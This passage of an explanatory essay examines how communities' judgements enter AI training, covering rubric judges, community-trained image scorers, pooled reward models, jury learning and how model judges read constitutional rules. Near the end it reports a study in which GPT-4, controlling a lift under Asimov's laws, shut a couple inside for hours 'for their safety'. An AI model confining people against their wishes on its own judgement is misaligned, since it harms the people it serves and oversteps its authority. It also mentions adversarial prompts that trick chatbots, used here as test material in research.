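| Chundan Vallam (boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0% |

Rejecting every picture would give higher raw agreement than the judge on four objects, the same on the saree, and lower only on the guide cane. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure here, because a method that rejects everything is useless for finding good pictures.

The final column is closer to what a developer needs to know before using the judge as a filter. For the notetaker, 8 per cent of the pictures were good and 92 per cent were bad. The judge approved 65 per cent of the good ones and 17 per cent of the bad ones. The good pictures it approved were therefore 0.08 × 0.65 = 0.052 of the total, and the bad ones it approved were 0.92 × 0.17 = 0.156, so only about a quarter of the notetaker pictures it approved were good.

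A fairer score averages the judge's success rate on good pictures with its success rate on bad ones, so a judge that rejects everything gets 50 per cent. By this measure, the judge scores between 74 and 88 per cent on the cane, notetaker, drum and saree, so it can tell good pictures from bad to some extent. It scores 56 per cent on the board game. The boat has no score because none of its pictures were good. These figures are rough, because only four of the 50 notetaker pictures were good.

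Agreement on individual criteria can mislead in the same way. The judge agreed with the human on whether a cane was deformed for 84 per cent of canes, but it caught only about one of the nine deformed ones. It agreed almost perfectly on whether a cane had white sections, but the human found white sections on every cane, so the test couldn't show whether the judge would spot a cane without them. The human found valid braille in 10 per cent of the notetaker pictures, while the judge found it in 66 per cent. Half of what the British participants had asked for concerned whether a blind person could use the object, and the judge was often poor at assessing this.

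The board game had a different problem, which was that the judge rejected 78 per cent of the good pictures. Much of this probably comes from the criterion about playing pieces. The judge recognised permitted pieces in only 27 per cent of the pictures where the human saw them, and a single mistaken "no" fails the whole picture. Even a much better judge, which wrongly failed good pictures on each criterion only 5 per cent of the time, independently, would reject about 30 per cent of them (1 − 0.95⁷) under the cane's seven criteria and about 40 per cent under the boat's ten.

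GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Johnson and colleagues did not try to improve its prompt or settings. A current model would probably detect more in the pictures, but its developer would still need to report results separately for good and bad ones.

### From 400 photographs to 300 ratings

Community Scorers start from photographs rather than written criteria. Thieme, Faia Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, describe how three organisations chose the photographs. One supports blind and low-vision students in Kenya, one represents Kenyans of short stature, and one represents people with dwarfism in the United States. Each organisation was paid, and a lead from each worked three days a week for three months.

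The researchers first asked colleagues about a community's values and got abstract answers such as "independence", with no indication of what that would look like. So the leads began by pinning up about ten photographs and explaining each choice. The lead from the Kenyan short-stature organisation chose a picture of three footballers mid-game because it challenged the idea that dwarfism limits an athlete. Each lead then decided which themes mattered most by laying out an imaginary magazine with a cover and five feature pages, and consulted members before assembling a Community Library of 400 photographs.

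The leads arranged the library to suit model training. Each theme had to have a similar number of sub-themes, and each sub-theme roughly the same number of photographs, typically about 20. This stops one subject from dominating what a model learns. It also means a community that cared far more about schooling than sport could not show this by including more photographs of schools.

Purely positive images could not easily express everything the leads wanted. The American lead discussed "separation staring", when people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. She was open to pictures of a better future but said she would feel validated if some still showed the staring, because it was true to life. An automatic scorer might need to rate a picture of people behaving badly highly if it accurately shows what the community experiences.

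The lead wrote why each photograph was a good representation and marked the important people and objects in it. GPT-4o turned each photograph and its explanation into a prompt for an image generator. The researchers sampled 100 prompts from each library and ran them through three generators, aiming for 300 pictures per community. The lead rated each picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). One community supplied fewer ratings than planned, and its scorer was unreliable.

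The researchers had considered asking for comparisons between pictures, as in ordinary preference training, but leads struggled to choose when one picture made a disabled person look like a child and another left the disability out, because both were equally bad. With separate ratings, a lead can give both a 1. Leads also could not reliably rate representation apart from image quality, so they gave one rating for the whole picture.

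A single rating also lets raters make judgements that a strict rubric excludes. The lead from the Kenyan organisation for blind students wanted pictures of learners with their hands correctly placed on a device, studying beside sighted classmates in a classroom that looked Kenyan. He would rate such a picture highly even if the generator drew the braille machine imperfectly. Under Johnson and colleagues' notetaker rubric, a comparable picture would fail if its braille were invalid.

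The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, for each community. They used 70 per cent of the community's ratings for training and the rest to choose the best version. Training took less than four hours on one chip. Each scorer takes a picture and its prompt and returns a whole number from 1 to 5.

### How well the scorers predict a lead's ratings

For the test, the researchers wrote 40 simpler prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated between 90 and 120 new pictures. The main measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of items. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside:

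τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. At 0.50, the scorer and the lead agree about which picture is better in 75 per cent of pairs. At 0.22 they agree in 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

| Community | Community Scorer | Phi-4 without fine-tuning | LLaVAScore | p-value for the lead over LLaVAScore |
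|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low vision, Kenya | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

LLaVAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was the strongest existing metric overall. According to the paper's abstract, Community Scorers align "significantly better" with community ratings than widely used metrics do. The reported tests support this against the untuned Phi-4 but not against LLaVAScore. Because there were three communities to test, the researchers applied a standard correction that lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017, and none of the scorers' three leads over LLaVAScore meets it. For the Kenyan blind community, another existing metric, CAIRE, came even closer, at 0.17. All three scorers beat LLaVAScore, so the advantage may well be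 real, but the samples are too small to establish it.

The near-zero results for the untuned Phi-4 show that training on a few hundred ratings improved the model a lot. They are weaker evidence that general models cannot identify what a community wants. Phi-4 is small, and its instructions included the community's name, a short description and the type of disability, but not the priorities the lead could by then explain clearly. A fairer comparison would use a strong current model with those priorities written out as a rubric.

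Another limitation is that the training and test pictures came from the same three generators, which the researchers had chosen because their quality varied. A scorer could do well partly by recognising each generator's style. In Johnson and colleagues' data, 90 per cent of one generator's guide canes passed the rubric and none of another's did, so a scorer could predict most of those results just by telling the two generators apart. Testing the scorers on pictures from a fourth generator would show how much they rely on style.

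The ratings themselves also shifted. The lead for the Kenyan blind community rated some pictures again six months later, and his agreement with his earlier ratings was 0.54 on quadratic weighted kappa, a score in which large disagreements count much more than small ones. The scorer's agreement with him was 0.24. His agreement with himself is a reasonable upper limit for the scorer, which still has considerable room to improve.

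When the lead changed his mind, it was often because he noticed a blindfold or an implausible guide dog he had missed before. The researchers interpret these changes as more refined judgement rather than random noise. If they are right, the scorer learned from ratings that the lead would now correct.

The researchers also tried the scorers as filters that keep only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untuned Phi-4 kept between 95 and 100 per cent of the pictures that leads had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers kept between 20 and 50 per cent of them, a significant improvement for every community. They also kept between 69 and 90 per cent of the pictures rated 4 or 5, so they are useful filters if a generator can easily replace the good pictures that are lost. But the untuned Phi-4 kept nearly everything, which makes it an easy baseline to beat, and the researchers report no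 similar test for LLaVAScore.

These filters also need other safeguards. Before leads saw the pictures, the researchers removed sexual or violent images and most others they considered clearly demeaning, such as a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf. This spared the leads from seeing those images, but it left the scorers largely untrained on the worst cases. According to the paper, nobody has validated the scorers as detectors of extreme harm.

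### Readable parts or a whole judgement

A community can dispute a rubric line by line. Someone who uses a guide cane with a curved handle can find the criterion that excludes their cane and ask the researchers to change it, which they can do without retraining anything. Developers can also use the criteria to see what to fix. Most of the failed drum images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 had decorative patterns on the drum's body, while several other image generators left out the black circular patch that gives the drum its tone.

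But a picture can satisfy every criterion and still be demeaning. The cane rubric would pass a correctly drawn cane held by a person drawn as helpless. This is partly because Johnson and colleagues told the British participants to ignore the scene and consider only the object, but checklists in general have the same limit. Someone could add a criterion about helplessness, but a judge would then have to interpret a much vaguer rule than "No curved handles".

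The scorer can take the whole scene into account, but it returns only a number. If it gave a picture of a blind shopkeeper a 2, the shopkeeper could not tell whether the problem was her cane, her clothes or the shop. The lead's reasons for choosing the original photographs remain in the library, but nothing links them to that score. The community would have to correct the scorer by supplying more ratings and hoping that retraining on them fixed the error.

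The two studies cannot show which approach predicts people's judgements better, because they used different communities, subjects and measures. Their strengths suggest using a rubric for the few requirements that a community considers absolute, and ratings or preference labels for judgements that are hard to put into words. For the carer's chatbot, "puts emergency advice first if breathing is failing" belongs in a rubric, but it might be easier to learn from a few hundred rated answers whether an answer leaves someone feeling fobbed off.

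### Should one person rate for everyone?

The researchers deliberately used a single rater for each community. They cite *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement to more cases, providing evidence about some fact, or having authority to decide. When annotators have authority, a developer has reason to follow their judgement because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees.

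The case for using a single rater is that the rater consults the community first. The lead from the Kenyan organisation for blind students held a workshop with 16 people with vision impairments, then visited urban and rural schools and consulted more than 50 members of the community. Participants could argue about priorities and change their minds, which strangers rating pictures alone cannot do. The lead could then apply those priorities to 300 pictures, sparing everyone else the tiring work. Pooling many separate ratings would include more people but might blur the priorities the participants had negotiated. Using an existing organisation also lets a community speak through a body it already has, rather than through people researchers happened to recruit.

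However, Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority merely by being an annotator. Annotators gain it, in his account, as a random or representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to respect. The Community Scorer paper adopts the idea of authority without using a random or representative group, and it describes no developer who has agreed to respect the leads' decisions. A lead might gain authority in other ways Coyne mentions, such as consent or democratic representation, but Thieme and colleagues mention no vote by members. Their leads volunteered, and came from organisations that Microsoft found through its own contacts and an international charity. One lead had helped to found her organisation, and another had been an administrative manager for 18 months. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that power relations between such organisations and their members may vary.

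An organisation also has its own purpose. The Kenyan organisation for blind students promotes education and assistive technology, and both were central themes in its library. Its lead's job is to support programmes that test assistive technology. Many blind Kenyans may well want the same emphasis, but a blind farmer who left school long ago might choose different photographs.

Using a single rater also hides disagreement. Johnson and colleagues' participants disagreed about a third of the workshop pictures, and the researchers could see which ones. One lead's ratings don't show where others would disagree, so a scorer trained on them can't distinguish a picture that would divide the community from one that everybody would accept.

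Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company appears to hand decisions to annotators but keeps most of them. The Community Scorer researchers, for example, chose the rating scale, the generators and the filter's cut-off. If a company used such a filter and it hid a good picture of a blind student, the company could say it was applying the community's standard, even though nobody in the community had seen the picture. The organisations have more formal control over their photographs. They decide who gets access to the libraries, and *Terms of Care* (2026) describes a modular licence that the three communities use to set their own terms.

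The consultations arguably fit Coyne's evidence model better, with the lead as someone unusually well informed about what members want. Researchers could then check the lead's ratings by asking members the lead had not consulted to rate the same test pictures, and seeing how well the lead's ratings predicted theirs. The published results cannot show this, because the leads supplied both the ratings that trained the scorers and the ratings that tested them.

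## What happens to disagreement when judgments become one reward?

A Community Scorer learns from one person's ratings, but most reward models learn from many people who disagree a great deal. The standard reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input, so it has to give a response the same score no matter who is asking.

### What the pooled figure leaves out

Suppose raters compare a blunt answer, a, with a gentle one, b. In one group, 60 per cent of all raters, people choose a nine times in ten. In the other group, the remaining 40 per cent, people choose it one time in ten. If everyone labels the same number of pairs, the share of labels that favour a is

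0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that fits this is ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. A reward model trained on either group alone would have learned a gap of about 2.2, in opposite directions for the two groups. The pooled gap doesn't show this split, because it would be the same if every rater were close to indifferent and chose answer a 58 per cent of the time. The labels never contained the raters' reasons, or how much each of them minded the other answer.

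Optimisation then turns the small gap into a large difference in behaviour. Take a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

odds of a over b = exp(gap / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the model gives answer a 58 per cent of the time, the same as the raters' labels. At 0.1 it gives a 96 per cent of the time, and at 0.05 more than 99 per cent. An engineer who lowers β to get a better-scoring model also decides, probably without meaning to, that 40 per cent of people will nearly always get the answer they usually reject. Under the group-aware consensus that selected the public constitution, a statement with this pattern of support would have scored 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and failed.

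No setting of β solves the problem. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 51–49 split in which a model can either disappoint 49 per cent of users every time or alternate between answers and disappoint everyone about half the time. In the 60–40 example, always giving answer *a* matches people's choices 58 per cent of the time, while mixing the answers in proportion to the labels matches them only 51 per cent. A model given each user's group could reach 90 per cent.

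### An unplanned Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's income or the instructions the rater followed. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference training ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count, so pooling judgments of more than two possible responses amounts to an election under that voting method.

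In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the options. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. Suppose 100 people judge three answers to the carer's question about morphine:

| Response | 60 raters | 40 raters | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer only | First (2 each) | Last (0) | 120 |
| Direct answer, then a referral | Second (1 each) | First (2 each) | 140 |
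| Referral only | Last (0) | Second (1 each) | 40 |

The middle response wins, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer the direct answer to both of the others. Many people would welcome that compromise, but it wins only because the comparison includes the unpopular bare referral. Without the referral, the direct answer would have won by 60 points to 40. Whoever generates the responses for comparison can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

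The 60 raters could also get the answer they prefer by lying. If they pretended to like the compromise least, the direct answer would win with 120 points, ahead of the referral on 100 and the compromise on 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to do this. A paid rater who knows nothing about the other raters is unlikely to act on it, but an organised group in a public consultation might.

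The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses equally likely to come up. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, and each person's influence also depends on how many pairs they label. Someone who labels 1,000 pairs has a hundred times the influence of someone who labels ten, unless the developer corrects for it.

A Borda count also does not reflect how much is at stake for each person. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point less useful to 80 per cent of students and 20 points more useful to the other 20 per cent. Mentioning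 it then adds 3.2 points of usefulness on average, but four in five comparisons favour leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the higher average benefit. Numerical ratings can, at least in theory, because a model fitted to ratings learns their average. However, one person's 5 may not mean the same as another's, and averaging gives more power to people with extreme views, which can be dangerous. Comparisons and averages agree when the hidden differences affect every response in much the same way, but they can disagree when a minority cares a great deal about particular responses, as the poorer students do.

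The remedy proposed in the same paper is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Developers can treat a wide range as a possible sign that people disagree or that their instructions conflict. The researchers tested this on Anthropic data in which some responses were labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They gave the reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A standard model scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. When the researchers used a score near the bottom of the predicted range instead, the better of their two versions made this error for 13 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the standard model's.

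This is good evidence that a reward model can detect a conflict nobody labelled, but the developer cannot learn from the model who disagrees or why. The developer also has to choose which part of the range to use, and using the bottom of it nearly gives the strongest objectors a veto.

### Letting models of people vote on food donations

An earlier project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), used a Borda count on purpose. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that can use it. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against driving distance.

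The researchers built a separate model of each participant's priorities. Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty, how long they had waited since the last donation, and a few other factors taken from earlier interviews. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whichever model represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five their own rules. One of the five chose his own rules because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case choices, even though the learned model predicted 90 per cent of his new answers and his rules only 76 per cent.

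The method of asking also affected the answers. One staff member thought about travel time when she compared pairs, but gave more weight to income and poverty when she wrote rules. She kept the model learned from her comparisons as the more practical one. Both models came from her judgments but differed, so neither simply recorded a preference she had held all along.

For each donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. The researchers averaged the shares that participants proposed and divided each group's share equally among its members:

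| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Each staff member therefore had about five times as many votes as each representative of a recipient organisation. The participants agreed on this openly, because the staff knew the whole operation. But the people who ate the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people and that they knew little about how the deliveries worked, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

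*WeBuildAI* also reports a simulation on 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 100 means that one organisation gets everything, the human dispatchers' allocations scored 68 and the algorithm's scored 42. That is weak evidence that the votes worked, because choosing recipients at random would have scored 32. The median poverty rate where donations went rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, which is more convincing because random choice would not favour poorer areas. The median journey fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Nobody had yet tried the algorithm on live donations, where volunteers could turn down a journey.

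Disagreement remained visible after the vote. Dispatchers made the final choice from a list of twelve organisations and could see each group's average ranking of them on the screen. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, and learned from the models that some did not. One volunteer found that staff gave less weight than she did to poverty and access to food, a difference she could not have seen in a single pooled reward. She still considered the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less.

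### When every option is wrong

Participants in Pittsburgh could say how much poverty should count relative to distance, but no set of weights could express the view that the charity should hire drivers. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue that this is a general limit of collecting preferences. Their example is an algorithm that San Francisco's school district introduced in 2011 to assign children to schools. Families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and the algorithm tried to satisfy those rankings. The district hoped for fairer access and more diverse classrooms, but by 2018 segregation had worsened, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

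The rankings used by the algorithm were a poor measure of what families needed. Families without a car could not realistically choose a distant school with no bus route. Well-off parents often relied on one another's advice and favoured the same few schools. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them, so that children could get a decent education without leaving their communities. A parent who agreed could not express this by ranking the existing schools. Giving every child their first choice would still have left the schools heavily segregated.

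Robertson and Salehi still think preferences can be useful where people have fairly equal power and resources. They suggest letting families weigh priorities such as distance or language programmes, help set the algorithm's rules, and discuss what the whole system should achieve. The comparison between school places and chatbot answers is imperfect, because giving one family a place can deny it to another, whereas a chatbot can give two people different answers. But raters who compare chatbot answers have the same difficulty as families if the answer they want is not among those shown.

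The answers people are asked to rank often leave out values that some of them hold. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and personal freedom or security. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers clustered around secular and individualist values, a region that covered only 41 per cent of participants' preferences. When they took four answers from one model, as a developer might for a ranking task, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values or a concern with security.

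Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" may want comfort that draws on their faith. If the chatbot offers four answers to choose from and all are secular, they can only pick the best secular one, and the label will record a preference for it. Recruiting more religious raters won't fix this, because they will rank the same four answers.

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to ask one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. On average, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. They then trained Llama models towards each value in turn. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers expressed the value better than the original models only about half the time, no better than chance. Those trained on the varied sets did so roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

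The choice of candidates therefore has a large effect on what a model can learn. But GPT-4o, not people, picked the preferred answers in this experiment and also judged the results, so the experiment does not show that religious users liked the new answers. A developer who adopts the method also has to decide which kinds of diversity matter, because a model prompted for "diverse values" will produce the differences it has learned. Raters also still cannot reject all four candidates.

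### Keeping the names on the votes

A developer can study disagreement only if the dataset records which rater made each judgment. A widely used older Anthropic dataset of 169,352 comparisons lacks this information. Zhang and colleagues included it in their Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether a close result comes from indifference or from two opposed groups. Raters explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons.

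The PRISM dataset, the source of the survey answers in Grounded Constitutional AI, has fewer judgments but more information about each person. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values, talked with several of 21 models about subjects of their own choice, and rated the responses on a sliding scale, which let them give every response a low rating. All of them used English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

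Kirk and colleagues used the data to test what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. In the American sample, a model chosen by 100 random white participants was slightly better for the population on average than one chosen by a representative 100, but it was worse for non-white participants. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

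The model rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. These differences are less reliable because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

Keeping people's identities in a dataset does not change a model by itself. An ordinary reward model trained on PRISM or Community Alignment still pools everyone's judgments into one reward. To avoid this, the developer has to choose a method that uses those identities.

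### Choosing the jury

One such method keeps annotators' judgments separate until the last step. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applies it to detecting toxic comments, a task on which annotators often disagree. The system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The person running the software then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their verdicts and combines them. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse the decision.

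Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the study. Compared with the annotators in the original dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard pooled model.

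The choice of jury is now explicit, so people can argue about it. But moderators make that choice, not the people whose comments they moderate, and a moderator could keep adjusting the jury until it gave the verdict they wanted. The jurors also never see the comment. Someone who once labelled a batch of posts may go on "voting" for years, with no chance to hear another juror's argument or change their mind.

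### A reward for each person, or for each group

Barreto and colleagues go further and give each user a reward model of their own, without training one from scratch. Their model learns a set of features that many raters' choices have in common, and a separate list of weights for each person:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, φ is the list of features and w_h is the list of person h's weights. The dot means the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature tracks directness and another referrals to professionals. The carer might have weights of 2 and −1, and a more anxious user 0.5 and 2. A purely direct answer then scores 3 points higher than a bare referral for the carer and 1.5 points lower for the anxious user. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, which takes about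 30 comparisons.

According to Barreto and colleagues' mathematical analysis, a consultation with a given budget does better with many raters who each label a little than with a few who label a lot. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many comparisons each makes, because the dataset contains no information about people unlike them.

Most of the tests used artificial users rather than real communities. These users liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons, the method predicted a new user's choices about 70 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. When the researchers used the personal rewards to pick the best of up to 40 ready-made responses, the users preferred those picks to a pooled model's more often than the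 reverse. Another test used reward models trained on human data in place of people, and the method usually matched or beat the pooled model. These tests don't show how a chatbot trained on such rewards would treat real people over time.

Personal rewards also suit some disagreements much better than others. Two people can each choose how direct a chatbot is with them without harming the other. But if they disagree about whether it should write demeaning jokes about a third person, giving each of them what they want ignores the third person. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences can conflict with other people's interests and with their own. A developer therefore still has to decide which features users may adjust, which is hard when the features are learned and have no names.

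When a decision must be the same for everyone, an alternative is to give each affected group its own reward and combine the rewards openly. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei do this in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* for decisions such as whether to approve a loan. For each group, a model estimates how desirable every action and outcome is, from 0 to 1. A "compromise function" then selects the action.

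The rule used to combine scores can decide the outcome. Suppose a large loan is worth 0.9 to the bank and 0.2 to the applicant, while a smaller one is worth 0.5 to each. A rule that adds the scores picks the large loan, by 1.1 to 1.0, but a rule that protects whoever does worst picks the smaller one. Software by Vineis and colleagues tries several rules and selects the one that performs best on measures the user has chosen, such as accuracy or fairness. In two case studies, the resulting decisions did better on several measures than decisions based only on predicted outcomes. Users still make a value judgment, but they make it by choosing the measures rather than the rule. Scoring everyone on a common scale also brings back the problem of intensity, because a bank's worst outcome and a family's worst outcome may both score 0.

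*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute. It suggests that the models could rank the options and choose among them by Borda count, as in Pittsburgh. The researchers did not try this and ran their systems centrally. They also mention weighting each contributor's vote by how much their model adds to the system's results, which would favour contributors who can afford to build good models.

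If a chatbot keeps a separate model for each group, somebody must also decide which one answers each user. The carer might belong to a group of carers, a church and a trade union whose members want different things from a chatbot. The obvious solution is to let him choose, provided he knows he can. Guessing his group from his name or wording would treat him as a typical member of a group he may disagree with.

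Rubrics could carry some of the participants' reasons into the reward, which none of these methods does. A developer could use rubric items like those OpenAI's participants wrote directly as a training reward, so that a response earned points for mentioning failing breathing as the carer described it. But if the carer's item deducts two points for a referral and another participant's item awards five, someone still has to set the weights before the model can learn from either.

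## Does a model read a rule as the participants meant it?

Suppose a community has agreed on the rule drafted from the carer's remark: answer the question before suggesting professional help, unless someone may be in immediate danger. A model judge must choose between two responses to his question about morphine, one that begins with a referral and one that answers directly. His mother was dying, so the judge could reasonably decide that she was in immediate danger and prefer the referral, which is what he had complained about. Another judge might take the exception to cover only sudden emergencies and choose the direct answer. In constitutional AI, a rule reaches the model in training only through another model's critiques and choices, so what the model learns depends partly on how the judge interprets the rule.

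*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every preference decision as a small act of interpretation. The judge has to work out what the user wants, decide which principles apply, settle any conflict between them and pick a response. A rule has interpretive ambiguity if reasonable readers would apply it differently to the same case. In an extreme example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After being told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it shut a couple inside for their safety and kept them there for at least 16 hours of the story.

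### How often judges disagree

He and colleagues measured how often models disagree about whether a response follows a rule, using 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. They asked five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether the chatbot's response in each of 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 per cent. One required the response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

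Counting a conversation as disputed when even one judge dissents can overstate disagreement. If each of five judges independently dissented from the obvious answer 13 per cent of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the conversations (1 − 0.87⁵). For at least one to dissent in 85 per cent of them, each judge would have to do so nearly a third of the time, which is hard to dismiss as occasional error.

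The researchers' main measure, entropy, takes account of how the judges divide:

H = −[P(yes) log₂ P(yes) + P(no) log₂ P(no)]

P(yes) and P(no) are the shares of judges who gave each answer. H is 0 if all five agree, and an even split would give 1. For a 3–2 split, H is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or about 0.971. A 4–1 split gives about 0.722, so even one dissenter raises H a lot. H does not show which judges are right, and it would also be 0 if all five misread a rule in the same way.

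Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a rule applied at all. A judge might say that a cake recipe fails to recognise universal equality because it never mentions equality, or that it complies because nothing in it opposes equality. The researchers had also adapted Anthropic's rules, which ask which of two responses is better, to ask whether a single response complies. Their figures are therefore good evidence that the wording leaves a lot open to interpretation, but they don't show how many preference labels would change in actual training if a developer replaced the judge.

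### Rewriting the rule, or prescribing how to read it

Legislatures can amend an unclear law, and courts have conventions for interpreting it. He and colleagues tried a version of each. To test amendment, they had a small model rewrite five of the most ambiguous rules and rewarded it for reducing disagreement and staying close to the original text. They measured disagreement by having one judge model apply each rule in twelve ways, adapted from conventions of legal interpretation. They then tested the new wording on 5,000 other conversations.

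| Subject | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Do not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | Respect | Do not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, speech and religion | Respect | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
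| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimise | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The average would be 0.413 if one of the twelve readings in every conversation differed from the rest. After the rewrite, disagreement on that rule was equivalent to one differing reading in about one conversation in twelve.

Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in these revisions, but the first three rules now demand less. A cake recipe arguably fails the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies a ban on promoting torture. Judges can agree more easily about a ban because most conversations comply with it trivially. However, the ban doesn't give participants what they wanted if they hoped the model would speak up against cruelty. Another version of the method strayed much further from the original meaning, turning the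 rule on long-term risks into an easily checked requirement to include an original song or rhyme promoting safety.

The second remedy was to keep the rules unchanged and tell the five judges how to read them. For example, a "narrow" reading keeps to what the words strictly cover, while a "broad" one follows the rule's purpose. On the five rules that had divided the judges most, disagreement was at or near its highest without such instructions. Most of the twelve ways of reading reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one removed more disagreement than it created.

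Leaving the reading unspecified can also favour one reading over another. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, but most read a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly. If a community had proposed that rule and wanted it read broadly, it would have needed to specify that.

### Who combines the principles?

Principles can conflict even if every judge understands each one identically. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that when one principle favours response A and another favours response B, the list of principles alone cannot determine which response to prefer. Whoever applies the list has to decide which principle matters more.

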